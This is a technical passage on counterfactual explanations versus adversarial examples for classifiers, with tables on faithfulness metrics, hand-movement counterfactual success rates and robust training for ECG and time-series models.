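A realistic counterfactual is easier to read, but it may not describe the classifier correctly. Some researchers regard an oscillating edit as an adversarial example that explains nothing. Kostrzewa and colleagues write that adversarial-looking patterns undermine users' trust and give no meaningful guidance. Others reply that if an oscillation changes the prediction, the classifier does respond to oscillations, and a method that allows only realistic edits can hide this.

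### Counterfactual or adversarial example?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two differences: attacks usually spread the change thinly over many variables, and the altered inputs don't come from a possible world.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that neither sparsity nor being possible in the real world distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example. Some attacks change only a single pixel and still explain nothing. Attackers have also printed altered images and photographed them, and the classifiers still failed, so such inputs can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift think the difference depends on what the changed variables mean. People understand a change of income, but not a change to one pixel or one sample of a waveform. This suggests that an edit to a heartbeat explains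 something only if a cardiologist can recognize the shape that changed.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the two differ mainly in how they relate to the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual may be classified correctly. If an image classifier were always right, a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial examples would exist.

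By this definition, a smooth edit can be adversarial too. Han and colleagues' smoothed ECGs changed the network's diagnosis, but specialists almost always kept the original one. Keeping the edit on the data manifold doesn't prevent this either. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes latent-space searches that end at realistic images with the wrong label.

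The always-correct classifier also supports the other side of the dispute. If the same search finds adversarial examples for one classifier and none for another, those examples reveal a fault in the first. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal et al., 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, so we can't tell from the search method alone which of the two it has found.

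### What a realistic edit can hide

A realistic edit can fail to show part of how a classifier works. Suppose a second classifier has the same extra 0.3 at the ten important points as the classifier with 100 weights, but lacks its ±0.1 alternation. For both classifiers, the score must rise by 1.9 to change the class.

| Edit | Rise in score, with alternation | Rise in score, without alternation |
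|---|---|---|
| Zigzag of ±0.19 at all 100 points | 1.9 | 0 |
| Flat bump of 0.63 at the ten points | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A decoder that can only raise or lower the ten points together returns the same bump for both classifiers. However, interference that looks like the zigzag would change only the first classifier's prediction. In a recording sampled 100 times a second, 50 Hz hum from the power supply alternates at the same rate as the zigzag. A developer who saw only the bump would not know that such interference could change the first classifier's prediction.

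The alternation in this example is useless for classification, but a classifier can also rely on a strange pattern because the pattern helps predict the class. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) describes the theory that data often contain patterns that mean nothing to people but correlate with the classes. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

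Realistic edits can also include changes that are irrelevant to the prediction. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant's counterfactual changes her gender as well as the variables that matter. Gender then looks like a cause of the refusal, even if the model ignores it. The soft-DTW search carries the same risk, because it also moves points that don't affect the prediction.

Expert approval doesn't rule out either problem. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) reports that ECG specialists found its counterfactuals and heatmaps helpful for clinical reasoning and consistent with physiology. Their judgment is good evidence of plausibility, but they could also have approved of a bump that concealed the classifier's sensitivity to hum.

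### Measuring faithfulness

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, formally distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x | target class), the distribution of real examples of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | target class), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class.

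An edit can change the prediction without being faithful to the classifier. In one test, three methods each edited a handwritten 9 until the classifier labelled it a 7 with high probability. One result was almost identical to the 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, from REVISE, looked much more like a 7. REVISE searches the latent space of a VAE, so the appearance of its result depended partly on the VAE.

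Altmeyer and colleagues use a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, to find out what it has learned. They define an input's energy as the negative of its logit for the target class. Starting from random inputs, they repeatedly step toward lower energy and add a little noise, which produces samples of what the classifier associates with that class. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from these samples and its implausibility as its average distance from real target-class examples.

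Their search method, ECCCo, minimizes

L_class + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty

where L_class measures how far the prediction is from the target and the last term penalizes inputs that could reasonably belong to several classes. ECCCo needs no separate generator. The table shows results on California housing data for two groups of networks, one trained in the usual way and the other trained to model the data as well as classify them. Lower is better.

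| Training | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Usual | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Usual | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Also models the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Also models the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also models the data | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With the usual training, ECCCo's edits were the most faithful of the three and the least plausible. ECCCo and REVISE nearly agreed when the classifier had learned what real examples look like, so faithfulness and plausibility conflict less for such classifiers.

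The faithfulness measure favors ECCCo because ECCCo minimizes energy and is then compared with low-energy samples. Energy is also a questionable guide to an ordinary classifier. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%. Adding 5 to both logits changes the energy by 5 but leaves the probability the same. Ordinary training doesn't determine this shared offset, which can vary from input to input. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related result that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. The shared offset doesn't affect the gradients of the probabilities, which the Wachter loss uses.

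### When gradient searches succeed and copying fails

The hand-movement study by Zaidi and colleagues compares the two approaches on time series. For each of the 15 pairs of movements, they trained five classifiers on different splits of the volunteers, with a mean accuracy of 97% overall. The four methods they compared work as follows:

- GACP copies windows from similar recordings of the target movement.
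- GACP-Context also looks for windows whose surroundings match.
- NEPO uses gradients to edit the joint angles, with penalties for large, scattered or abrupt changes.
- Residual weakens the part of the signal that a learned model treats as specific to the class.

Zaidi and colleagues call the last two gradient-based. They made 13,500 attempts and drew the results as a counterfactual transition graph, in which each movement is a node and each edge shows how often attempts between two movements succeeded. The table gives success rates for five pairs. The last column shows how far the successful counterfactuals were from the nearest of three typical target recordings, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data vary in each direction.

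| Pair | Accuracy | GACP | GACP-Context | NEPO | Residual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes peg / fingertip touch | 98.5% | 0% | 2% | 80% | 53% | 10.9 |
| Clothes peg / large cube clockwise | 98.8% | 5% | 1% | 33% | 80% | 15.9 |
| Clothes peg / large cube counterclockwise | 98.9% | 4% | 1% | 87% | 93% | 23.5 |
| Fingertip touch / large cube counterclockwise | 98.9% | 49% | 39% | 100% | 93% | 3.5 |
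| Fingertip touch / small cube clockwise | 98.0% | 46% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Mean of all 15 pairs | 96.9% | 19% | 30% | 84% | 83% | 7.6 |

On the hardest pairs, the gradient-based methods produced results far from typical recordings of the target movement. For the clothes peg and the large cube turned clockwise, NEPO's distance was near 50, despite its smoothness penalty, and GACP's was near 6.

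Copying an entire correctly classified recording, as Native Guide can, always works, so I think Zaidi and colleagues go too far in concluding that copying fails where no realistic path between the classes exists. In the failed attempts, the classifier presumably still detected the original movement in the windows that weren't replaced.

A good classifier may keep its prediction when only a short piece of the recording changes. If someone opens a clothes peg and a short piece of the recording comes from a fingertip touch, the whole movement is still mostly opening a peg. It would be useful to know how much of the recording had to change before the prediction did. Having to change 80% suggests that the classifier uses evidence from the whole movement, while having to change only 5% suggests that it relies on a brief detail.

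NEPO's successes on the same pairs point to a weakness in the classifier, which assigns the target class to movements that don't look much like it. With only two classes, an edit can change the prediction just by removing evidence for the original movement, since the two probabilities must add up to 1.

These differences don't show up in accuracy. Two pairs in the table have the same accuracy, 98.9%, but copying succeeded in at most 4% of attempts for one and at least 39% for the other. The study covers only one dataset. The success rates of the gradient-based methods are also all multiples of 1/15, so they may come from only 15 distinct results per pair.

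### Fixing the classifier instead

If a classifier responds to meaningless oscillations, its developers can retrain it with adversarial training, which repeatedly finds small edits that harm the prediction and trains the network to give the edited inputs their original labels. In image classifiers, this also makes the gradients start to resemble features of the classes.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why. Let g be the classifier's gradient and g_off the part that points off the data manifold. Small random noise u changes the output by about g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²|g|², of which σ²|g_off|² comes from noise that leaves the manifold. The off-manifold share is therefore

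|g_off|² / |g|²

which is also the share of the gradient's energy that points off the manifold. Making a classifier relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise and making its gradient follow the manifold are the same thing, at least for very small noise.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in all directions, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real examples apart. It can become less sensitive off the manifold and still tell them apart equally well. In the 100-weight example, if no training series contains the alternation, removing it from the weights reduces the sum of their squares from 1.9 to 0.9 without changing any prediction on the training data.

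Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which indicate how to make an image more typical of the data. Moderate robust training made the two sets of gradients more similar with little loss of accuracy. Too much robust training made the networks insensitive even to real differences between classes, and both accuracy and similarity fell.

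The same limit would apply to a heartbeat classifier. If the classifier in the 100-weight example resisted changes of up to 0.2 per point, the zigzag would no longer be a valid counterfactual, but the 0.63 bump still would be. If it resisted changes of up to 0.7, it would also have to ignore the bump, even if the bump were the sign of an infarction.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) targets explanations more directly. It generates counterfactuals while a network trains and teaches the network to score real target-class examples higher than the counterfactuals. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the distance from counterfactuals to real examples by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and 6% on handwritten digits. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% uses a different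 measure and comes from a synthetic dataset of concentric circles.

Retraining a classifier can't explain decisions the old one has already made. Zaher and colleagues keep the original classifier and use a separate, robust image model to define which changes count as small. They report more meaningful edits, but the explanation again depends partly on a second model.

### What robust training has shown on time series

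There is little evidence for time series. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on student data, training each kind five times from different random starting points. For some courses, the counterfactual explanations of the adversarially trained networks agreed better on which features mattered and marked fewer features as important. However, these networks tended to overfit when they had few training examples, which is a serious drawback for datasets as small as ECG200. The comparison did not measure whether the edits looked realistic.

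*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) used the UCR archive, but it measured accuracy, resistance to attacks and training time. Han and colleagues suggested training ECG networks to prefer coarse features, because people read ECGs by features such as the time between beats and the shape of the P wave, a small bump before the main spike. They didn't test whether this would improve explanations.

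Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the same gradient search on an ordinary and a robust version of a time-series classifier and compares the edits' frequency spectra. Such an experiment would need only two trained networks and the measures described earlier.

### Choosing an explanation for its purpose

A developer who finds an unrealistic edit while debugging a model still has to check whether the fault it exposes matters in practice. If the edit contains a zigzag, the developer can add zigzags of various sizes to held-out recordings and count how many predictions change. If predictions change only at sizes that never occur in real recordings, the fault is mainly a security risk.

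A person who wants to understand a decision needs a counterfactual they can read, so a realistic edit is the better choice, but the edit must still depend on the classifier. One way to check this is to train a second classifier on randomly shuffled labels and run the same method on it. If the counterfactuals hardly change, they come mostly from the generator or the copied examples. Another check is to undo parts of the edit, leaving out any part that can be removed while the series keeps its new class and stays realistic. If a much smaller, unrealistic edit also changes the class, the explanation should mention this weakness in the classifier.

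Advice has to be true of the world as well as the classifier. Chukwu and colleagues distinguish explanations of a decision from recommendations, which assume that an action will have the same effect in the future as it would have had in the past. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets a loan by listing two more pets than she has. The edit is realistic and faithful to the model, but it doesn't help her repay the loan.
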